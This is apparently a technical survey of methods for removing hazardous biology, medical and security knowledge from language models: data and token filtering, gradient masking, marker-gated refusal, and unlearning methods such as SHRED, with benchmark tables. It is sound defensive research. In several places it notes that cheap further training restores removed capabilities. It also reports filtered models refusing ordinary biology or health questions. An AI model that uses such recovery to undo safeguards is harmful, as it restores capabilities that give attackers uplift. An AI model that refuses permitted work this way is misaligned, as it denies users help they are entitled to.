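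This pipeline accounted for benign science in its constitution, its ranking of the classifiers and its choice of threshold. Aggressive filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the team found no significant drop in science or in any other benign test, though the results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds. This is better evidence about an adjacent capability than a general benchmark would provide. But the ranking, the threshold and the final result all relied on the same MMLU questions, so the filter could have damaged science that MMLU doesn't cover.

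### A filter defined by taxonomy

Biologists have already labelled most known proteins by the organism they come from, and a filter can use those labels directly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins according to public databases of viruses and their hosts. They used four filters, each broader than the one before:

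| Proteins removed | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms | 4.77% |

None of these filters uses a description of what to keep. Even so, the models' error in predicting hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats (a unit of prediction error) at any model size. In the 650-million-parameter model, the error on viral proteins rose by 0.102 nats with the narrowest filter and 0.161 with the broadest. When trained without any viruses, the largest model was also much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins.

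The broadest filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, roughly 4% of those in the corpus, because they resembled viral ones. The team then tested the model's remaining performance on 3,000 non-viral proteins drawn at random, which would include only about 120 of these virus-like proteins. If the error on those 120 had risen by 0.15 nats, nearly as much as on viral proteins, the average error would have risen by only 0.006 nats. The reported results for this filter are within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's, so they are consistent with either substantial damage to performance on virus-like proteins or none.

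The team tested the narrower filters more strictly, by checking the 650-million-parameter model on virus families that these filters had left in the training data. Those families are much closer to the removed ones than a random protein is. The losses were largely confined to the removed families, and most of the exceptions were families with few test sequences, where the estimates are less reliable. This challenges the strong form of the claim, because a filter with no retain target in its training largely spared the adjacent capabilities that the team tested.

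The removal worked partly because the taxonomy already provided a precise boundary, though that boundary may not be the right one. In the largest model trained without viruses, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in predicting viral proteins. The team counts this loss as success because they set out to reduce performance on viral proteins, but a laboratory working on an HIV vaccine would see it as removing too much.

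Such a laboratory could restore the lost performance by training the model further on the missing viral sequences. This cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, and slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. An attacker with the same sequences could do it just as cheaply.

### Subjects that may not come apart

Viral proteins are labeled by origin, but documents about computer security have no comparable label. A defender can use a report of a software flaw to repair it, and an attacker can use the same report to exploit it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering has worked for entire fields of science or engineering but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, or for some narrower scientific topics. They leave open whether it works for computer security.

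O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that removing a small subset of documents can keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge, because such knowledge comes only from those documents. They suggest that a model can still pick up a tendency such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which requires no precise knowledge. They tested a model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and it was easier to corrupt when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers.

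Hacking probably falls in between. A filter could target the details of a particular exploit, which are precise knowledge, but much of the skill is ordinary programming, which a model learns from millions of harmless documents. Adding defensive material to the harmless examples would help only where defensive documents have distinctive features.

Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. They add that developers' documentation often omits how much data the filter removed or how much computation it used. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a filter failed because the subject it targeted was inseparable from benign material or because the filter was poor.

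## Removing tokens, or confining knowledge to removable parameters

A document filter discards a whole page because of what part of it contains. When Rathi and Radford ran a document classifier over a web corpus, it flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering also leaves medical text in the documents it keeps, since only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Filtering individual tokens should reduce both errors, at least where benign and harmful text merely share a page. Someone still has to decide whether a sentence about how cells copy DNA counts as medicine.

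### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and aimed to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their written definition of medicine covers virology, clinical information, human physiology and immunology. It excludes non-medical biochemistry and genetics, animal behaviour, public health, psychiatry, and pregnancy and childcare. They based this boundary mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used as tests.

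Labelling single tokens by hand would be very slow, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of "features", chosen from a large dictionary so that only a few are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model they used, responds to references to health and medical information, and another to research data on a single drug. The labelling had three steps:

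1. One language model wrote a description of each of about 16,000 features, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of those features were active at four or more standard deviations above their mean.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", the label can then spread from the last word to the whole phrase.

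The labelling rule requires two features because many tokens, including those from biochemistry, activate a general health feature without being medical. The rule therefore provides part of the protection for biology.

Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. It combines two language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" help to show whether the text is about disease or computers. About three-quarters of the training documents were academic papers, drawn equally from seven sources, including the biology archive bioRxiv. Roughly one document in nine therefore came from biology, the subject they most wanted to keep, which is a far larger share than in ordinary web text.

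Here the labels contain the retain target. The definition, the two-feature rule and the choice of papers all protect biology, although the language model's own training contains no term that does.

Once the corpus is labelled, the developer excludes medical tokens from what the model learns to predict. *Loss masking* still lets the model read those tokens as context, while *removal* replaces them with a placeholder.

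### What the finer cut removed

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare filters, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute if the filter removed tokens, and about one-thirtieth if it removed whole documents. Both fractions shrank as the models grew.

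Those two figures concern only medicine. A separate experiment with 521-million-parameter models provides better evidence on over-removal. The researchers varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50% and found that, for the same loss in medicine, token filtering caused a smaller loss in biology than document filtering did. On multiple-choice questions, the largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly below the unfiltered model in biology, and no worse than it in other subjects.

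The paper gives two sets of figures for open-ended medical questions. According to the main text, the token-filtered models' answers are 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and 10 times less correct. The chart's caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20, respectively. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the caption's factor is smaller for relevance and coherence but larger for correctness. Both sets indicate a large loss, but neither is safe to quote as a precise effect.

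When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and filtering more tokens, and with enough training the model can still learn the benign material from what is left. But more aggressive filters also made the models worse across the board, so compensating for bad labels this way leads to some over-removal.

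Good token labels can take little effort to produce, though. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier could also outperform the weak classifier that produced its training labels, while a larger document classifier could not.

### Refusals after filtering

Over-removal can also appear later, when the developer teaches the filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.

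The form of the refusal mattered. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model seldom refused ordinary requests, so I would not assume the first result holds for document filters in general.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to refuse by distinguishing material it has seen from material it has not. This works for medicine as a whole but gives poor control within medicine. In a test on their smallest models, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about pathogens but answer questions about strokes would need to separate the two topics before filtering, because the model may not be able to separate them afterwards.

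### Choosing tokens by their effect

The classifier selects tokens about medicine, which aren't always the ones a model learns medicine from. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, instead selects tokens by their estimated effect. In one experiment, the team further trained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on a mixture made up mostly of dangerous biology papers and estimated how much each token improved its answers to questions on dangerous biology. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering.

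A score of this kind measures only harm. A token that teaches both reverse genetics and school biology would score high, and the filter would drop it. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) addresses this with two reference models, one trained towards harmful behaviour and one towards the task the developer wants. The method scores each token in a fine-tuning set against both models and masks those that reduce safety while trying to keep those that are useful. The task model is an explicit retain target, and the designer has to supply data to train it.

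### Reserving parameters for the harmful subject

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep all the text and control where the model stores what it learns from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a version of *gradient routing*, which Cloud and others proposed in 2024. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. The training procedure then depends on the label:

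- For text labelled harmful, the model reads normally, but the update changes only the reserved parameters.
- For text labelled harmless, the procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains all the parameters in the usual way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Gradient masking handles unlabelled harmful text better than filtering does. If a classifier misses a harmful document, a filtered model learns from it as it would from any other. With gradient masking, the reserved parameters already hold most of what the model knows about the subject, so the missed document mainly changes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens,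 the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the missed material had leaked into the rest of the network, and leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows the "compute penalty", the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could give up and still match the result. (On this scale, a 30-fold slowdown is a penalty of about 97%.)

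| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties in general subjects because they replaced the missing articles with more text on everything else.

The weak filter did best for a developer who wants to keep medicine. Gradient masking removed more biology, but its penalty in the adjacent subjects was more than five times the weak filter's. Shilov and colleagues claim that masking offers a better trade-off because, at any given level of performance in the adjacent subjects during training, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Gradient masking therefore makes most sense for a developer who can train the model longer to recover the lost performance in those subjects. In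 the experiment with stories, filtering removed Spanish about as well as masking when the classifier missed none of it, and usually did less damage to English.

Gradient masking also does little about false alarms. A benign article wrongly labelled as biology updates only the reserved parameters, which the developer then deletes. The method might reduce over-removal indirectly, because missed documents do less harm, so the developer can use a classifier that flags fewer articles.

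In this experiment, the boundary between biology and medicine came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the explicit part of the retain target was again in the labels, which others had already written. The articles labelled harmless were a random tenth of those outside biology, so they acted as a general preservation term, with medicine and chemistry present only in their usual proportions.

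The same training run can also produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. With the default settings, the full model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version of the masking cut the penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved parameters still raised it to 88%. All of these models are small, and the researchers measured text prediction because the models could not answer questions about dangerous biology well enough to test.

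### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model reveals it. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished chat model on papers from the WMDP forget set, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions, training it to give the hazardous answer when the marker precedes the answer and to refuse when the marker is absent. The company serving the model never supplies the marker to the public. Withholding the marker doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

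To decide which sentences to mark, the team wrote two lists of keyword patterns. Twenty patterns describe laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid", "reverse genetics" and "gain-of-function", and thirteen describe clinical and public-health work, such as "patient", "cohort" and "outbreak". The team converted 1,000 sentences matching each list into vectors and measured hazard along the direction from the clinical average to the manipulation average. The clinical list is a short, explicit description of what to preserve, and it determines which sentences go unmarked. At the chosen threshold, the method marked 40.5% of the sentences. Marking 86% extended the method to general biology and lowered the model's accuracy in virology.

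The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, the main model in the study, in a test that imitates deployment.

| Condition | Dangerous biology | Virology | General biology | Non-STEM subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 53.6% | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| Trained, marker absent | 10.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| Trained, marker supplied | 80.4% | 53.6% | 84.9% | 89.1% |

Without the marker, the model refused 86.3% of the dangerous questions, but also 25.3% of those on virology and 20.4% of those on general biology. The general biology score fell by 23 points, a large loss for a subject the filter was supposed to spare. Lee and colleagues report in their main comparison that the method kept 93% of the original MMLU score, but that figure averages biology and virology with a much larger set of non-STEM questions. The knowledge is mostly intact, since supplying the marker brings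 it back.

Ordinary refusal training did worse in the multiple-choice comparison. A model trained to refuse without the marked answers declined 97 of 166 virology questions, while the Token Inoculation model declined 33. Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answer it is refusing to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more precisely, though the correlation across 24 runs was moderate (0.54). This fits the trouble Rathi and Radford's filtered models had distinguishing medical specialties.

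The cybersecurity version needed a fuller description of what the model should retain. In biology, the other training data was encyclopedia text, general conversation, common-sense questions and school-level science. For security, the team added 4,173 documents and 2,979 questions on benign aspects of the subject, because they considered benign security knowledge closer to the hazardous material and thought the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much. Given the refusals in general biology, a similar addition might have helped there too.

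### Training against the subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out documents and then uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. This is meant to make the model harder to retrain on the removed subject.

Glarou and Jaggi had a language model sort documents into medicine, three neighbouring fields (veterinary medicine, molecular biology and organismal biology) and other, with instructions to judge the subject and ignore the vocabulary. They then trained a classifier to separate the medical class from the other four and set two thresholds. The threshold for discarding documents caught 99% of medical ones, but more than half of what it discarded was not medical. The threshold for negative examples was much stricter because using a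 benign document as a negative example does more damage than discarding it. Of the documents it selected, 94% were medical.

The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers, relative to an unfiltered model, for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last column gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to restore the model's prediction of such text to the unfiltered level.

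| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU after filtering | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER damaged medical performance more than either kind of filtering did, but damaged biology performance only slightly more than document filtering did. It also took about 20 times as much text to undo, though that is still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Results were worse for the smallest models. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised the biology loss by 1.01, more than any other method.

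The row for token filtering is less favourable than Rathi and Radford's results. Token filtering damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, almost the same ratio as for document filtering. This ratio is a crude measure because the two losses needn't rise in proportion. Glarou and Jaggi also hid 20% of all tokens, about twice the share at which their token classifier was most accurate. Rathi and Radford's comparison at equal medical loss is a more direct test. Still, the advantage of filtering tokens rather than whole documents seems to depend on the classifier and the threshold.

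DETER has no retain term. When Glarou and Jaggi tried one with a different suppression objective, general loss and resistance to retraining barely changed, but each suppression step took more than three times as much compute. They concluded that the ordinary training between suppression steps already protects general capabilities.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that general loss can barely change even when a neighbouring subject is severely damaged. An optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, keeps running averages of past updates. In their main experiments, ordinary training and suppression used separate averages. When the two shared averages in a small model, general loss changed by only 0.01, but the increase in loss on biology text went from 0.57 to 25.60, which made the model worse than random guessing at predicting that text.

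## Unlearning with and without a retain set

DETER relies on ordinary training between its suppression steps to protect the rest of the model. A developer who applies unlearning to a finished model doesn't have this ongoing training and usually uses a retain set instead, though some researchers claim their recent methods work without one.

### The objective and its main versions

Most unlearning methods have the same two-part loss as Li and colleagues' CUT, a forget term plus a weighted retain term. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) gives this general form and writes the weight as λ. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the changing model gives to a text or answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and E is an average over the forget set or the retain set. The first three formulas follow Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should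 Remain After Forgetting?*

- **Gradient ascent** minimises E_forget[log p]. This is ordinary training with the sign reversed, and it has no retain term.
- **Gradient difference** (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set: E_forget[log p] − λ · E_retain[log p].
- **Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) minimises (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)], where β is a setting. Researchers often add a retain term to it. A simpler variant, SimNPO, drops p₀ and adjusts for the length of the answer.
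- **Representation misdirection** (RMU), the later form of Li and colleagues' CUT, works on activations: E_forget‖h − c·u‖² + λ · E_retain‖h − h₀‖². Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's vector for the same text, u is a fixed random direction and c is a scale. Hazardous text ends up with meaningless activations.

### How gradient ascent damages unrelated behaviour

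A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, a small change in its score changes log p by 1 − p times as much. In ordinary training p rises towards 1, so the gradient on the score shrinks as the model learns. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out that in gradient ascent p falls towards 0, so the gradient grows to its full size and stays there.

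The prediction loss, −log p, also has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when p, the probability of the correct token, is one half, 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so gradient ascent can always increase the loss by making p smaller. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that weights and gradients can grow without limit under these conditions. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), the model can reduce p either by lowering the score of the correct token or by raising the scores of other tokens, which may then appear where they don't belong.

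Gradient ascent affects the model outside the forget set mainly because forget texts also contain ordinary English. In the sentence "the virus was then grown in human cells", it lowers the probability of "was", "then" and "in" along with every other word. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason simple methods often impair general ability.

The damage from one small step can be estimated. Write g_forget and g_retain for the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget text and on some other text. Gradient ascent moves the weights by η · g_forget, where η is the step size, so the loss on the other text changes by about

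η · (g_forget · g_retain).

The dot product is positive if the same change in the weights would improve the prediction of both texts, as one would expect for two texts in the same language. Each step that worsens the prediction of the forget text then also worsens the prediction of the other text, and the steps don't shrink as the forgetting succeeds.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) measured this overlap when the forget set included text that the model had never seen. The unseen text had a far larger dot product with the retained data than the memorised text did, and it caused most of the damage. One likely reason is that memorised text starts with p close to 1, where the push is weak. Padding a forget set with loosely related papers as a precaution can therefore cause damage.

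The collapse was fast in the experiments in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, where the error on retained text exploded within tens of steps and the utility score fell to 0.000. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports a slower collapse in Llama-2-7B over 300 removal requests. With gradient ascent, the model finished at 27.0% on MMLU, close to guessing, and 0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When the team added a descent term, presumably on retained data, it finished at 41.0% and 20.0%. A reference model for the same requests scored 47.3% and 27.3%.

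NPO and RMU address part of the problem without any retain data, because their forget losses cannot fall below zero. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β).

This weight is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and approaches 0 as the model forgets. NPO therefore makes smaller updates on an answer it has already suppressed, but these updates still lower the probability of every token in the answer, including the ordinary ones.

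### What a retain set repairs

Researchers mostly compare these methods on three benchmarks. TOFU has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each; researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE tests whether a model made to forget either BBC news articles or Harry Potter books can still recite that text, answer questions about it, and answer questions about retained text. RWKU covers 200 famous people whom models learned about during pretraining.

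The table shows how much each method kept. The TOFU and MUSE figures come from Cong and colleagues, and the RWKU figures come from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). The TOFU column is a utility score from 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10% of the authors. The MUSE columns give scores out of 100 for answers about retained text. The RWKU column is the percentage of retained questions that Phi-3 Mini answered correctly after unlearning ten people.

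| Method | TOFU | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 55.5 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 46.0 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 46.5 | 23.7 | 38.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.57 | 50.1 | 60.1 | 45.6 |
| RMU | – | 49.6 | 0.8 | – |

Gradient ascent uses no retain data, while GradDiff and RMU use it by definition. NPO and SimNPO are harder to classify, because Cong and colleagues give formulas for both without a retain term but count them among the methods that needed all 3,600 retain examples on TOFU. The safest comparison is therefore between gradient ascent and GradDiff, because they have the same forget term and differ only in the retain data.

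On three of the four tests, the retain data prevented a total collapse. The retain data mattered more as the forget set grew. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, gradient ascent, which uses no retain data, kept slightly more utility than GradDiff, which does (0.48 against 0.46). At 5%, gradient ascent kept 0.33 and GradDiff 0.45. At 10%, gradient ascent kept none, while GradDiff kept 0.43.

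On MUSE-Books, GradDiff's score for retained knowledge fell from 69.1 to 0.4, even though it used retain data. It also scored zero on both tests of the forgotten books, whereas a model retrained without the books still scored 30.3 on the questions about them. The retain term counteracts the forget term but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of retained knowledge, and in this run the forget term outweighed it. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark, reported in the SHRED paper discussed below, GradDiff's score fell from 0.669 to 0.372. The two papers measure retained knowledge differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it, so the outcome probably depends heavily on the settings.

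*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports the same instability on WMDP, the benchmark closest to a real safety filter. With WikiText as the retain set, GradDiff cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 54.5% to 25.6% on dangerous questions about biology and computer security, but its MMLU accuracy also fell from 60.8% to 27.1%. On the smaller Phi-1.5B, GradDiff barely changed accuracy on the dangerous questions (43.3% to 43.0%) and still lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points. Adding encyclopedia text to gradient ascent therefore failed to produce a usable filter for either model. The choice of retain data, which the next section discusses, may be part of the problem.

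A retain term that compares the changed model with the original can also resist damage only after some has occurred, because the term and its gradient are both zero when training begins. Singh and colleagues found that this matters when the developer trains the model to give a fixed refusal. With the commonly used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the forget term's gradient is largest at the start, before the retain term can respond. They replaced KL in both terms with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded and gives the forget term a small gradient at the start. In pairwise comparisons of general answers, where 0.5 means as good as the original model, their version scored 0.48 and the KL version 0.36. Both versions had nearly eliminated the facts they were trained to forget.

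Their results also show that a utility score can miss a collapse in the model's answers. After gradient ascent on RWKU, Phi-3 Mini answered 2% of the retained questions and lost almost every pairwise comparison with the original model. It still scored 57.2% on MMLU, down from 63.4%, because MMLU scoring depends only on which of four options the model assigns the highest probability.

### SHRED

A retain set takes time to collect and may be unavailable when a removal request arrives. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples across the four benchmarks in its experiments and treats unlearning without a retain set as essential for real-time removal. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) make the best case that a developer can do this in *SHRED*.

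Their method starts from the observation that gradient ascent wastes most of its force on words that nobody wants to remove. In a memorised text, names, dates and technical terms are harder to predict than punctuation and stock phrases. This ordering usually survives even when the model has learned the whole text well. SHRED uses it to divide each forget text into tokens to suppress and tokens to protect:

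1. The original model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. SHRED skips the opening tokens, because these are hard to predict only for lack of context.
2. It ranks the remaining tokens and selects the least predictable share, P, for forgetting. The default is 50%.
3. It builds a target distribution for each position. At a forget position, it takes the original model's prediction, sets the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescales the rest. At every other position, it leaves the original prediction alone.
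4. It trains the model to match these targets at all positions, using one loss: the sum over positions of KL(target ‖ new prediction).

In practice, SHRED saves memory by comparing only the most likely tokens at each position. A second variant also sets to zero the other tokens that were likely under the original model at a forget position, so that the model cannot paraphrase.

Suppose a forget text says that an author "was born in Karachi in 1951". SHRED would probably suppress "Karachi" and "1951" and keep the original predictions for "born", "in" and the punctuation. The model still learns to predict a place after "born in", but a different one. The SHRED model gave a fluent but wrong date when asked about an invented author's birthday. The GradDiff model repeated a Cyrillic token about 60 times.

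### SHRED against methods with retain data

Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with gradient ascent and six methods that trained on the retain set, including CEU (cross-entropy unlearning). They also used Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch with known texts inserted into the training data. The table gives a measure of how much forgotten material remains (lower is better), followed by utility (higher is better). The scales differ between columns.

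| Method | Retain data | TOFU | MUSE-Books | RWKU | Hubble, biographical facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – / 0.63 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 80.1 / 63.5 | 1.000 / 0.501 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.181 / 0.454 | 0.030 / 0.196 | 8.1 / 24.5 | 0.394 / 0.503 |
| GradDiff | Yes | 0.000 / 0.625 | 0.219 / 0.372 | 9.2 / 28.0 | 0.988 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.663 / 0.613 | 0.298 / 0.512 | 54.9 / 60.5 | 0.835 / 0.499 |
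| CEU | Yes | 0.002 / 0.636 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 26.5 / 58.2 | 0.430 / 0.501 |
| SHRED | No | 0.055 / 0.637 | 0.237 / 0.519 | 27.7 / 56.5 | 0.113 / 0.512 |

The paper claims that SHRED offers a better trade-off than the other methods on all four benchmarks. The table supports this for the biographical facts in Hubble, where SHRED removed far more than any other method without reducing utility, and for MUSE-Books. It does not support the claim for RWKU, where CEU left slightly less of the material to be forgotten and kept slightly more utility. On TOFU, SHRED and CEU are practically level. On a second Hubble test, with literary texts, SHRED's scores match those of plain gradient ascent to three decimal places. The claim is also based on charts that include many settings of each method, and another setting of SHRED may beat CEU on RWKU.

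SHRED's main advantage in these results is that it never failed badly. CEU did well on TOFU and RWKU but lost all utility on MUSE-Books, and GradDiff left the biographical facts in Hubble almost untouched. SHRED's score on retained text did fall noticeably on MUSE-News, from 0.552 to 0.389. Even so, a developer who had to pick a method before seeing any results could reasonably choose SHRED over every method in the table that uses retain data.

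SHRED also loses little utility when trained for too long. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 over tens of thousands of extra steps. When Hu and colleagues made three removal requests in a row, SHRED lost 0.08 in utility, while NPO and RMU each lost about 0.15. They also tried to restore the forgotten answers by training on 40 of the 400 examples. The score for forgotten knowledge rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU, compared with 0.05 for a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

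### Suppressing every token

The ablation on P tests whether the protected tokens can replace a retain set. With P at 100%, SHRED suppresses the memorised token at every position, so no tokens are protected. This is essentially the earlier method UNDIAL. Of the five values of P tested on TOFU, 100% led to the most forgetting and the largest loss of utility. The trade-off between the two was worse than at smaller values, and utility drifted further during training. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. The best results came at 50% to 75%.

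UNDIAL also takes its targets from the original model's predictions and changes only the memorised token, so a bounded target alone does not explain SHRED's results. Leaving some positions completely unchanged also contributes to them.

### Whether retain data biases a model

Hu and colleagues argue that a retain set can itself do harm, because it ties the model to whatever the set contains. They support this by breaking the TOFU utility score into parts. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

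| Questions about | Original model | CEU | GradDiff | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors to keep | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Training on TOFU's invented authors had interfered with the model's knowledge of real ones before any unlearning. CEU and GradDiff kept training on invented authors and did not fix this problem. SHRED partly fixed it. For example, the original model named the wrong author for the novel *Train to Pakistan*, but the model named the right one after SHRED.

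This shows that retain data can preserve a fault, but the fault came from TOFU's unusual setup, in which researchers first overtrain a small model on fiction. The improvement also appears mainly in the model's probabilities. When Hu and colleagues compared the wording of the model's answers with the correct ones, SHRED scored about the same as the original model on real authors and slightly lower on world facts.

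The first row matters more for a safety filter. The invented authors to keep are the closest thing in TOFU to an adjacent capability, since they share a format and a kind of fact with the authors to forget. SHRED lowered the probability of correct answers about them by a quarter, while CEU left it unchanged. An overall utility score hides this, because the gains on distant knowledge make up for the loss nearby. In this breakdown SHRED's overall score is 0.66, higher than the original model's 0.63. (The main comparison gives SHRED 0.637, so even the overall gain may be very small.)

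### When a whole subject has to go

TOFU, MUSE and Hubble provide the developer with the texts to forget. The goal in WMDP is to remove a domain, but its forget set is only a sample of that domain. SHRED can suppress a fact only if the fact appears in a forget text, so Hu and colleagues consider WMDP outside SHRED's scope.

They tried the computer-security part anyway, using 1,000 documents. SHRED lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by about three to five points. More aggressive settings lowered it further but caused MMLU scores to collapse. To find out why, the team checked whether any substantial word from each correct answer appeared in the forget documents. It did for 46.1% of the questions. They read the first five matches, and only one reflected shared knowledge. In another, "special" in the answer had matched "specially" in a document about memory on Android phones. They estimate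 that the documents could have taught a model perhaps 10–15% of the answers, although five questions are too few for a reliable estimate.

The same word check found matches for 92.9% of the biology questions, so SHRED might do better in biology. But matching words are weak evidence, and Hu and colleagues report no biology run.

RMU reduces scores on these questions much more because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole domain, including facts that the forget documents never mention. Hu and colleagues consider this a drawback. A developer who wants to prevent cyberattacks would probably consider most of it a success, but such broad disruption could also damage defensive security knowledge. SHRED's precision protects the rest of the model but also leaves most of the dangerous domain intact.

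### Two other methods that need only forget data

FLAT avoids a retain loss by training the model to give a safe alternative answer to each question in the forget set. The developer supplies the alternatives, and training shifts probability to them from the original answers. In Cong and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, FLAT kept a higher utility score than GradDiff after forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors (0.54 against 0.46), the same score after 5% (0.45), and a lower one after 10% (0.32 against 0.43). FLAT needs questions and answers, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* left it out of the WMDP comparison, where the forget set consists of plain documents.

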